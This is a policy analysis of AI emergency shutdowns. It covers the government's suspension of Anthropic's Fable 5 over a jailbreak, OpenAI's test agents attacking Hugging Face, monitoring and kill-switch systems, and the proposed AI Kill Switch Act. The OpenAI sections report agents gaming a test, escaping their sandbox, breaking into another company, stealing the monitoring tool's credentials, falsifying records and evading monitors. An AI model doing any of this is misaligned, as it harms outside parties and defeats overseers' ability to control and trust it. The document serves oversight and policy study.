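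The suspension covered Anthropic's website, its coding tools and its API, the interface other companies' programs use to send requests to a model. According to *Claude Fable 5 went offline in 72 hours*, a guide for developers, any program that requested either model by name got an error, and retrying didn't help. Anthropic's other models kept working. The guide recommended switching to Claude Opus 4.8, which already handled the requests that Fable 5's safeguards had flagged. The halt also reached Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which resell Anthropic's models through their clouds, since Anthropic later had to re-enable Fable 5 on all three.

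Anthropic had refused requests where they arrived and left its customers' own programs running. The order left no time for work in progress to finish, so an agent halfway through a job would have failed at its next request.

The shutdown is good evidence that a developer can withdraw a hosted model worldwide within hours. It worked because Anthropic obeyed and had kept the weights private, so every user depended on servers run by Anthropic or by a company that had agreed to resell its models. The letter could not have shut down copies of the weights held by others. Three and a half hours is fast only by government standards, and would have been far too slow for Knight Capital.

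### What customers lost

Subscribers lost the least from the suspension. Their plans were to include Fable 5 for fourteen days, until 22 June, according to MacRumors' *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5, Its First Public Mythos-Class Model* (2026), and they lost the last ten. When the model returned, Anthropic included it in their plans for another week, for up to half of each subscriber's usage limit.

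Companies that had built products on Fable 5 had more at stake. Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, sued the government over the order. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), Legion said that Fable 5 was integral to building and operating its platform. It also said that each day without the model eroded its ability to survive, Thubron reports in *A legal tech startup is suing the US government*. As the plaintiff, Legion had reason to stress its losses, and it had used the model for at most three days. Other companies may have depended on Fable 5 without choosing it. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* points out that some software automatically adopts the newest model, and advises companies to search their systems for anything still set to use the two suspended models.

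The order was meant to prevent cyberattacks, but it hurt defenders, because organisations that were using Mythos 5 to find and fix their own weaknesses lost access to it. Anthropic described Mythos 5 as the strongest cybersecurity model in the world.

### How serious was the bypass?

Both sides accept that Amazon's researchers got past a safeguard, but they disagree about what that exposed. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, made the government's case publicly. According to the law professor Alan Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), Sacks said that a partner trusted by both sides had demonstrated a jailbreak that could make a cyber weapon operable, and that Anthropic had refused either to fix the jailbreak or to pull the model. In July, Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks. Kessler heads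 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls within the Commerce Department. When members asked whether BIS had done this analysis, he pointed to another part of the department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to S&P Global (2026).

Anthropic called the bypass narrow. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the technique had turned up a few minor vulnerabilities, all previously known. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) added that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities. It also said that in one case Fable 5 had produced code showing how to exploit a flaw, and that all eight other models Anthropic tested could do the same. Katie Moussouris, head of the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request and told Axios that the government's response seemed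 far out of proportion to it.

Anthropic ran those tests itself and had a lot of money at stake, but its claim is specific enough for Amazon or the government to refute, and neither appears to have done so publicly. If the claim is right, the material Amazon's researchers obtained added little to what attackers could already get elsewhere. One of the eight models, Kimi K2.7, belongs to a Chinese family of models whose developer publishes its weights, and an order to an American company could not withdraw those weights.

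The comparison doesn't fully settle the question, because officials also had to consider what a determined attacker might get by pushing the technique further on a model that Anthropic itself thought too dangerous to release without safeguards. Anthropic says that the technique exposed none of the abilities unique to Mythos, and that thousands of hours of testing before the launch had found no universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous behaviour. It also says that researchers from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, the evaluators Kessler cited thought highly even of the safeguards Fable 5 had when the government acted.

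The order's standard is harder to defend than the worry behind it. Anthropic suspects that no developer can currently make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, and many security experts agree, according to Herrera and Nolan. If a narrow bypass were enough to justify a withdrawal, the government could withdraw any model. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models weren't national security threats because they fell short of the bar Mythos had set. The distinction is coherent, but Lutnick's letter gave Anthropic no reasons, so other developers couldn't tell where the bar was.

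Anthropic and the government already distrusted each other. In the weeks before the launch, Anthropic had told officials that it was giving an earlier Mythos model to about 50 organisations beyond the 111 they had approved. Officials suspected one of the additions, a South Korean telecommunications firm, of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic says the company quickly cut off a global telecommunications company when asked. Anthropic was also fighting the Pentagon in court for designating it a supply-chain risk, which led some people to suspect that the government was singling it out. A White House official told Axios that the Pentagon dispute was completely unrelated.

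### Is using a model an export?

The government didn't publish its order. Bloomberg obtained the letter and published it on 16 June, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. It was an "is informed" letter, which BIS can use to tell a single company privately that it now needs a licence for a particular transaction. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the Commerce Department has often used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. No earlier letter had covered every foreign national in the world.

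The letter cited two legal powers, which the law firm Mayer Brown examines in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that authorises interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military-intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities give that concern some factual basis. But it calls a worldwide licence requirement on these grounds unprecedented, because the requirement applied to people of every country and to every purpose.

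American law also treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. Under this "deemed export" rule, the order could cover a Canadian programmer in California. But the rule applies only if something has been released, and the programmer receives answers to her questions, never the model itself.

Rozenshtein published his analysis on 15 June, before the letter came out. He thought the legal authority plausible and the facts murky, and distinguished three things the government might be trying to control:

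- **The weights.** These fit export law best, because they are the technology itself. But they never leave the company's servers when someone uses the model, so controlling them would affect Anthropic's foreign employees and hardly anyone else. It might even lock out researchers needed to fix the safeguards.
- **Dangerous outputs.** Export rules cover information necessary to develop or use controlled items, which could include instructions for a cyberattack. That would arguably let the government restrict particular answers. A ban on all foreign use would make sense only if Anthropic's filters couldn't reliably block those answers, which is exactly what the two sides disputed.
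- **Any use of the model.** This would justify the order as written, but export controls haven't traditionally applied to software that foreigners use remotely. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend them to remote access, which suggests that its members thought the existing law didn't go that far.

The published letter weakened the second theory, probably the government's best. Harvard Law Review notes that the letter imposed the licence requirement on the two models themselves, without mentioning particular outputs or the controlled items they might help someone build. BIS had also issued three advisory opinions, in 2009, 2011 and 2014, that treated remote use of cloud software as outside its rules. According to Mayer Brown, the opinions were still on the BIS website.

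The government could reply that access lets a rival copy a model's abilities by training another model on huge numbers of its answers, a process called distillation. Harvard Law Review doubts that this turns access into a release. Under the deemed-export rule, showing a foreigner a program's human-readable source code counts as an export, but supplying the finished program doesn't, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously work back from it to the source code. It is hard to see why distillation, which is also laborious, should be treated differently.

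Some lawyers are more sympathetic. *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, by the export lawyer Loveless, sets out the case that export controls have always covered intangible technology and that a frontier model is the kind of capability they exist to govern. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground", partly because courts have treated published code as protected speech. The objections look stronger under the current wording of the rules, but no judge ruled on them. Legion sued on 23 June and dropped the case after the government lifted the controls, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026).

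The FAA's order grounding the 737 MAX was easier to challenge than Lutnick's letter because it cited its evidence and included instructions for operators on seeking court review. The letter went privately to one company and gave no reasons. Kessler testified that it hadn't needed sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. An emergency may well justify acting before such a review, but there was no sign of a review afterwards either.

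### A return on unpublished terms

On 18 June four members of Congress, two from each party, asked Lutnick what criteria he would use to restore access and who would decide. They requested an answer by 26 June in a letter that Rep. Liccardo's office published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). On the day of that deadline, Lutnick wrote to Anthropic, allowing it to restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations.

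| Date | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 9 June | Released to the public | Released to a small group of partners |
| 12 June | Withdrawn from everyone | Withdrawn from everyone |
| 26 June | Still withdrawn | Allowed for listed organisations and Anthropic's foreign employees |
| 30 June | Export controls lifted | Export controls lifted |
| 1 July | Back worldwide on Anthropic's own products, with cloud resellers to follow | Available to a set of US organisations, with wider access under discussion |

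The letter of 26 June also exempted the listed organisations' foreign employees. This solved the problem that had forced the complete shutdown, because Anthropic now had to check only whether a customer was on the list. Perhaps a similar list on 12 June would have kept Mythos 5 running for its known partners, though it would not have helped Fable 5's public users.

Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also makes Fable 5 refuse more harmless requests during routine programming. Anthropic also promised to give the government early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, report serious jailbreaks quickly, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. It says these promises partly continue existing work, so it is hard to tell how much it gave up to get its models back.

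Lutnick's letter mentions a commitment on "protocols and standards and releases" but doesn't elaborate, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Perez describes the reopening as staged and conditioned on evidence. The sequence of events fits that description, but nobody outside the talks can tell whether the classifier, the promises or better relations led to the reopening. Two weeks earlier, a source familiar with the administration's thinking had told Axios that the solution might simply be a change of attitude at Anthropic.

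Anthropic is now drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. An agreed scale would have given both sides a clearer basis for their arguments on 12 June. But the developers writing it have an interest in keeping their own products on the market, so the government would need to test the scores for itself.

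Mythos 5 remained restricted. On 30 June, after the export controls had ended, Anthropic was still coordinating with the government on which other domestic and foreign partners could have access to it. Anthropic's status page (2026) lists the model as in service in August, and Pulsetic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026) reports that a successor, Mythos 5.1, was running by 3 September.

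Other developers had reason to pay attention. On the day Mythos 5 began to return, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to partners approved by the government, as Semafor reports in *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. Kessler told the House committee in July that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they ignored the voluntary process for sharing new models with the government before release. That threat makes the voluntary process close to a licensing system, though without published standards or a right of appeal. Rozenshtein thinks Congress must supply the standards and a procedure if the government is going to switch models on and off, and the AI Kill Switch Act is one attempt to do this.

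## A developer halts its own agents: OpenAI in 2026

A month after Anthropic took Fable 5 offline, OpenAI had to stop agents that it was testing on its own computers. The agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, from 11 to 13 July 2026. OpenAI didn't begin to halt the tests until 19 July, six days after the attack ended, even though this should have been easier than taking Fable 5 offline. OpenAI needed nobody's permission and had no customers to cut off.

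The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and had tried to isolate the agents from the internet and from each other. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, the agents exploited previously unknown flaws in software on the company's research network, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems.

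The agents were trying to cheat. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which may be impossible, and agents stuck on those looked for other ways to pass. METR, which tests AI models, reviewed the agents' behaviour with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages on an improvised shared board and about 700 joined the attack. Most ran a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and about 5% ran GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells.

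Some agents that came across the board declined to take part, and a few wrote in their reasoning that the attack was unethical. Their refusals did not stop the attack, because the other agents carried on, just as one official's refusal would not have stopped Robodebt.

### Warnings from May to July

In late May a team at OpenAI saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet when it shouldn't have been able to. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the leaders who handled a security incident in July still didn't know about the board or understand why it mattered.

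On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about suspicious activity inside the research network. Staff correctly traced it to ExploitGym agents, which were using a shared service both as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test, although they had the means to stop it and good evidence that something was wrong. OpenAI gives no reason for the advice. Perhaps the staff took signs of hacking to mean that the test was working as intended, since it was a test of hacking ability.

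A week later the agents overloaded the shared service. On 5 July responders found that an intruder had gained administrator-level control of it. They took it offline, saved its storage for investigators and revoked the agents' credentials. They repaired the flaws they had found and resumed the tests on 7 July. Within about a day agents had used a different flaw to get back on the internet, and they soon had a new message board. The agents attacked the software again because OpenAI had made the restart depend on fixing it, without asking why they were attacking it.

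### Nine days to trace the attack

Nobody halted the attack on Hugging Face. It wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, for reasons METR's reviewers couldn't establish.

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to find out whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data.

At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual use of internal accounts. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, five and a half hours later. During that delay, agents read 956 passwords, keys and other secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool itself, and took control of one of the machines running the test environment. The delay was more than seven times as long as the 45 minutes in which Knight Capital lost $460 million.

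OpenAI still did not know that this was connected to Hugging Face. On 20 July its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face had already revoked two of them while responding to the attack, and its own investigation had found the address of an OpenAI server. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this exchange as the moment OpenAI discovered that it was responsible. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its role the following day.

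It therefore took nine days from the start of the attack to link it to OpenAI's agents. Hugging Face had evidence of the harm but could only defend its own systems. OpenAI, which could stop the agents, learned what they had done by accident while trying to help.

### Ten days to find every copy

In the first hours of 20 July, responders shut down six workloads that the agents had created, removed 22 administrator accounts and disabled 311 repositories that the agents had used for messages. OpenAI then blocked ExploitGym from running, cut the research machines' connections to the outside and removed the shared service.

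These steps closed the test and the routes out of it, but OpenAI was also using the research model elsewhere. By 23 July staff had reported shutting down every workload that used that family of models, and had locked up its weights. On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model and its descendants. On 29 July it shut down one more version, which staff had since found in light use.

Halting one model family inside one cooperative company took ten days from the alert that prompted it. Anthropic had withdrawn Fable 5 worldwide in three and a half hours by refusing requests, but OpenAI's researchers kept copies of their model's weights in several places. OpenAI had developed the model but had no complete list of where it was running, and an outside authority would presumably have known even less.

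GPT-5.6 Sol remained available to customers throughout. OpenAI defends this by noting that the agents ran without the safeguards on its products. In its later tests, attempts to compromise infrastructure were more than 100 times less frequent when the model ran with the instructions and software that surround it in ChatGPT.

### What OpenAI paused

The July incident led to several pauses in OpenAI's wider research. On 18 August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused some reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. It did so partly because of Astra, an upcoming model that hadn't taken part in the attack. OpenAI had said on 7 August that it couldn't rule out that Astra had critical hacking abilities, and its Preparedness Framework required it to slow development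 until the safeguards were ready. OpenAI told the White House voluntarily, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

| When | What OpenAI paused | What it required before restarting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From late July | Research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access | A separate decision that each workload could resume safely |
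| Two weeks, announced on 18 August | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Hardened research environments and wider monitoring |
| Until 28 August | The largest planned reinforcement-learning run | New safety and security requirements |
| 20 September to 1 October | Training, evaluation and tool use for the most capable models | Repairs to newly found flaws, and no internet access |

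OpenAI itself decided on each of these pauses and judged when its conditions had been met. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations to the company's leaders, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees safety, but the August statements don't say who made each decision. They also mention no outside check before a restart.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives some of the evidence behind the company's confidence in August. OpenAI built a test from the hardest ExploitGym tasks and added tempting targets that were off limits. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, went after those targets in 56% of runs, while Astra never did. That is a large improvement, but OpenAI designed the test around the incident it wanted not to repeat, and a model that passes it could still misbehave in an unfamiliar situation.

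On 20 September, 23 days after the largest run restarted, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI contained it and began its widest pause. It then had teams of agents attack its defences. In a statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI acknowledged that the agents escaped their restricted environments and reached the live internet. The company fixed the weaknesses they had found and resumed training on 1 October. It published its account of this work, *Securing our frontier model training environment*, three weeks later.

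The outside reviewers METR and Redwood did not report on the defences until 22 October, after training had resumed. They described several weaknesses from a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness that affected its product safeguards. They hadn't verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

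OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Holding back a release protects customers, but it wouldn't have protected Hugging Face, because the agents that attacked it hadn't been released.

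### From an alert to an automatic shutdown

OpenAI's main response to the delays of June and July is a new rule about alerts. Its monitors are AI systems that examine a model's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. Before July they covered many training runs and most internal coding, but not ExploitGym. OpenAI now requires them for every training run and evaluation in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. It estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the monitored work.

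The response depends on how severe the alert is. For the most serious alerts, the system pages safety, security and research staff at any hour. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

On 27 June, staff knew that the alert was genuine and still let the test run. Under the new rule, the default response to a genuine alert of that severity is to pause. If the rule had applied to the alert at 12:03 on 19 July, staff would have had to stop the agents by about 12:33, two hours before the agents read the store of secrets.

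Software can still do a lot in 30 minutes. On 11 July, agents shared working credentials with the rest of the group 26 minutes after first getting data out of a Hugging Face server. OpenAI also allows itself up to 30 minutes to send an alert after its monitors detect a problem, so an agent could have an hour before anyone had to stop it.

OpenAI is therefore working on a system that would end an evaluation automatically if the staff it pages don't respond quickly. The company describes its end goal as "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". In its products, a monitor on Astra-class models can already stop a customer's task by itself. OpenAI warns that the monitor will sometimes stop legitimate work.

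By November OpenAI had also built a central switch called Control Room, which CIOL describes in *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*. Every research job has to register and receive an identifier. Whenever the job requests output from a model, the software running the model checks that the job still has permission. If a researcher or a monitor has revoked it, the model produces nothing more for that job, though the job's own program may keep running. A revocation can take up to 35 seconds to take effect, because the software stores each permission briefly instead of checking with Control Room every time.

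If Control Room fails or is attacked, all requests to the models are blocked until it recovers, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. OpenAI had already applied this rule to frontier research and was about to extend it to the rest. A research laboratory can tolerate these interruptions because stopping an experiment rarely hurts anyone.

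Models have interfered with their own shutdown in contrived tests, but the July incident gives a more practical reason to keep the controls where an agent can't alter them. In about 7% of the transcripts that METR examined, agents had falsified records of actions, always on a small scale and in ways that were easy to spot. Given this and the stolen credentials for the monitoring tool, it is unwise to rely on an agent's own records or on any switch it could reach with stolen access.

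Control Room does not rely on the agent's program, but an agent that gained enough access could try to run a model outside Control Room. OpenAI says it continually checks for this. It has not published an independent test of the switch, or figures on how often it has used the switch and how many of those stops were false alarms.

The 35 seconds also exclude the time before a person or a monitor gives the order, which was most of the delay in the summer. OpenAI says its current monitors would have paged staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but it made that estimate after improving its monitoring with this incident in mind. The Insider reports that the monitors caught the model that got out in September, which is better evidence that they work.

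### Anthropic's pauses and its abandoned pledge

Anthropic also decides for itself when to pause. In February 2026 it dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer do so unless it had a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The change is reasonable in one respect, because a pause by one company may achieve little if a less careful rival carries on. But the promise now lapses when competition is fiercest, which is when a company has most reason to cut corners.

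In August, after OpenAI announced its training pause, Anthropic said its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Less than two weeks later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic disclosed that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and had suspended its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks.

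Anthropic's latest pause is more ambitious. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would postpone the first and most expensive stage of training its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that no incident prompted the delay and that smaller-scale research is continuing. Amodei said Anthropic would extend the pause if it wasn't satisfied with its security by January. By the start of December, OpenAI had been training its most advanced models again for two months.

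### Should the developer decide?

OpenAI could have stopped the July agents faster than any outsider. Its staff could read the agents' reasoning, work out which test had caused an alert and cut off the machines. A regulator would have had to ask OpenAI for all of this, and might not have known that the research model existed, since only a few OpenAI employees used it.

OpenAI also acted against its short-term commercial interest. It says the new security work brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and it held back its largest run for weeks although no law required it to. OpenAI had its reputation to protect after accidentally attacking another company, but the pauses were still expensive.

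The case against leaving the decision to developers rests mostly on what happened before the attack became public. OpenAI's staff saw the warning in late May, judged in June that a test could continue, and restarted the tests in July without understanding what had gone wrong. Nobody outside the company was in a position to disagree. Each of these may have been an honest mistake, but a company that loses time and money by stopping will tend to err towards continuing.

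OpenAI's record on disclosure is more mixed. It made a public disclosure within a day of linking the attack to its agents, but the warnings from May and June became public only in late August. By late October, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents.

OpenAI also set the limits of the outside review. Three researchers spent six days on its premises, but OpenAI chose the period they could examine, 26 June to 13 July, and could remove non-public information from their report. The reviewers say they noted any important removal, and they praise OpenAI's staff for being forthcoming. But their remit excluded OpenAI's investigation and response, so they couldn't assess why stopping the agents took so long. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has since called for independent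 researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with access to the models and training data. In November OpenAI agreed to let four outside organisations assess its safeguards from within.

The summer's events are a good reason to let a developer's staff stop a system immediately, without anyone's approval, but not to let the company decide alone that a system may keep running or is ready to restart. Amodei seems to have reached a similar view of his own industry. In his November essay he called voluntary measures insufficient and asked Congress to make independent testing compulsory, with a regulator able to block the release of a model that proves too dangerous.

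## The AI Kill Switch Act and California's proposals

Congress already had a bill on emergency shutdowns when Amodei asked for a regulator with the power to block releases. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The bill would require the largest AI companies to maintain the ability to shut down their systems, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown.

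The sponsors claim in a press release, Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), that the bill addresses the problems behind both the Hugging Face attack and the June order against Fable 5. The bill's text fits the attack awkwardly and hardly fits the Fable 5 case. Timing may partly explain this, since the version Lieu published, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion.

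### Which companies the bill covers

The bill applies to AI systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power, at US market prices for cloud computing. It covers a company that operates such a system, offers it to others through a hosted service or something similar, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year, counting affiliates. It exempts anyone who offers a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use.

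The bill would not cover a start-up with an expensive, dangerous model and few customers. It probably also wouldn't cover a company that publishes a model's weights without running the model for anyone, though that company couldn't withdraw other people's copies anyway. The bill could cover a cloud company that resells another firm's model, which is useful because the cloud company may be able to stop copies the developer can't.

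The revenue test is badly worded for new models. Fable 5 had been public for three days when the government acted, so it had earned nothing the year before. If the $500 million has to come from the same model, a developer's newest model would not be covered until at least the following year. The test makes more sense if it counts revenue from all of a company's expensive models together. The Department of Homeland Security could settle the question, because it would have to update these definitions by rule within 90 days of enactment and every year after that. It would also need to revisit the $100 million threshold, because if the price of computing halves, a developer can use twice as much before reaching it.

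### What companies would have to be able to do

The Secretary would act through the director of the department's cybersecurity agency, CISA. Within 90 days, the agency would have to issue a rule requiring each covered company to be able to:

- stop the system from producing output;
- cut off its users;
- suspend an account, a user or a pattern of use that the company or the Secretary has identified as a risk;
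- shut the system down.

Under the Act, CISA would have to consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing a system, disabling one capability or moving a dependent service to an earlier version, but it could decide against them. Lieu's office says companies would also have to be able to throttle their systems, but the text leaves that decision to CISA.

The bill doesn't define a shutdown, and a company could sincerely but wrongly claim that it can shut down its models. OpenAI took ten days to find every copy of one family of research models, and Knight Capital's compliance staff thought the firm was compliant until its router malfunctioned. The bill doesn't expressly require companies to keep a list of copies or to hold drills. The government would be required to verify a shutdown only after ordering one, although its power to investigate and demand documents might expose a problem sooner.

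### How the government would order a halt

The Secretary could order a halt after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. The Secretary would first have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but wouldn't need their agreement. Any of these counts as a covered incident, unless it happens during structured testing:

- **Interference with a shutdown.** Someone or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
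- **Serious harm.** The system does something its developer or operator didn't intend, causing at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage.
- **Concealment.** The system hides a capability, an intention or an action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- **Loss of control.** The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend, for example by changing its safety restrictions or getting access to its own weights without permission.

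Only the serious-harm category requires anyone to have suffered harm, so the government could act on a warning sign, such as an agent hiding its actions from a monitor. But the trigger is also very sensitive. If the hospital's purchasing agent began choosing suppliers for quick replies instead of low prices, it would arguably be pursuing an unintended goal, and an official could call that a loss of control. The main protection against overreaction is that the order must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident.

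A company that receives an order would have to preserve the model's weights and telemetry (records of how the system has been running), notify users and operators where practicable, and confirm that it has complied. CISA would verify compliance, for instance by an audit or an on-site inspection, and the Secretary would report to Congress. Preserving the weights lets investigators study the fault and lets the company restart the system later, but it also leaves a copy that someone could steal or run.

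The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and would have to obey the order in the meantime. The Secretary would have five days to answer, with silence counting as a refusal. The company would also have 60 days from the date of the order to ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review it.

After a hearing, the Secretary could fine a company up to $20 million for each day it violated the emergency provisions, and up to $2 million a day for other violations. A company that earns $500 million a year takes in about $1.4 million a day, so it could hardly afford to resist. One that earns more than $7.3 billion a year takes in more than $20 million a day, and might pay the fine while it fought the order. The Attorney General could then ask a court to intervene.

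The bill is weakest on how a halt ends. Its orders have no expiry date, and it sets no conditions for restarting. The Secretary would have to tell Congress about the determination behind an order, but wouldn't expressly have to give the company reasons. Only the company could use the appeal procedure, so a customer such as Legion LegalTech couldn't appeal. By contrast, when the FAA grounded the 737 MAX, it had to begin a proceeding at once, and that proceeding eventually produced a published list of repairs.

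### Would it have covered the Hugging Face attack?

The bill excludes incidents during structured testing, and OpenAI's agents were taking a test when they attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI could argue that the attack was part of the test, because the agents were trying to pass it. The government could answer that the agents had left the test environment by the time they reached Hugging Face. The bill defines red-teaming, the deliberate probing of a system for flaws, as testing in a controlled environment, which supports the government. But the exclusion also covers "other structured testing", which the bill does not define. The government has the better argument, since a break-in at another company is not a controlled test, but a court could disagree.

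Lieu's office blames GPT-5.6 Sol for the attack, but most of the agents ran the unreleased research model, which had no customers or revenue. The bill could still apply to that model if it cost enough to develop, because the shutdown duties cover any "covered technology" of a covered company. OpenAI would presumably be a covered company because of the models it sells.

Even if the bill had applied, an order probably wouldn't have stopped the attack, because the government would have had to know about it, and OpenAI itself didn't make the connection until a week after the attack had ended. The bill's reporting rule, which would give companies 15 days to report a covered incident after becoming aware of it, might have helped more. If what OpenAI's staff saw in late May had counted, the government would have heard by mid-June. A report on the alert of 27 June would have been due on 12 July,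 when the attack was already under way. Whether either report was required would have depended on the same disputed exclusion for testing.

### Would it have covered the Fable 5 bypass?

The bill almost certainly wouldn't have authorised a halt of Fable 5. Nobody reported any deaths or damage from the bypass, and the model didn't hide anything or resist a shutdown. It gave Amazon's researchers what they asked for. The government could call that a loss of control only if it treated a jailbreak as the model pursuing an unintended goal of its own. Even then, the exclusion for testing might have covered the researchers' work.

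In June officials were worried about what attackers might do next, but the bill's emergency power requires an incident that has already occurred. Some supporters describe it more broadly. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, praised it in the sponsors' press release for letting the government act when a system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm". In the bill, the words "credible risk" appear only in the passage on the milder measures that CISA would have to consider requiring, not in the power to order a halt.

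The ability to suspend a pattern of use is the closest fit. The Secretary could have identified the Amazon technique as a risk, and Anthropic would have needed the means to block it without cutting off everyone else. Blocking the technique would have been a much better response than a worldwide withdrawal. But the bill clearly requires only the ability to suspend, and it is doubtful that the Secretary could have compelled Anthropic to use it without a covered incident.

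The bill also wouldn't stop the Commerce Department from sending another export-control letter, so officials who found the new procedure too demanding could send a letter instead.

### California's second attempt

California nearly enacted a shutdown law in 2024. S.B. 1047, sponsored by state senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers of the largest models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly. It would also have required outside safety audits and clarified developers' legal liability. According to TIME's *California AI Policy Report Warns of ‘Irreversible Harms’*, the bill passed both houses despite fierce opposition from the industry. Critics feared it would stifle innovation and crush open-source AI.

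Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. According to *California Needs AI Law to Protect from ‘Irreversible Harms,’ Experts Say* (Jackson, 2025), he objected mainly because it targeted every large model regardless of risk, instead of high-risk models of any size. The same objection applies to the $100 million threshold in the AI Kill Switch Act, although CISA could adjust the threshold by rule.

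In 2025 Newsom signed a milder law, S.B. 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes it as a compromise that favoured transparency over control. Developers have to report only incidents that involve deaths, injuries or an actual catastrophe, which the law defines to include at least 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in theft or damage. An attack like the one on Hugging Face could easily go unreported.

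Newsom changed course after that summer's attacks. On 18 September 2026 he ordered state agencies to recommend changes to the law by 16 November, including ways to require a kill switch. The order itself didn't require any company to install one, as CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* points out. The order also sped up two new laws on independent auditors.

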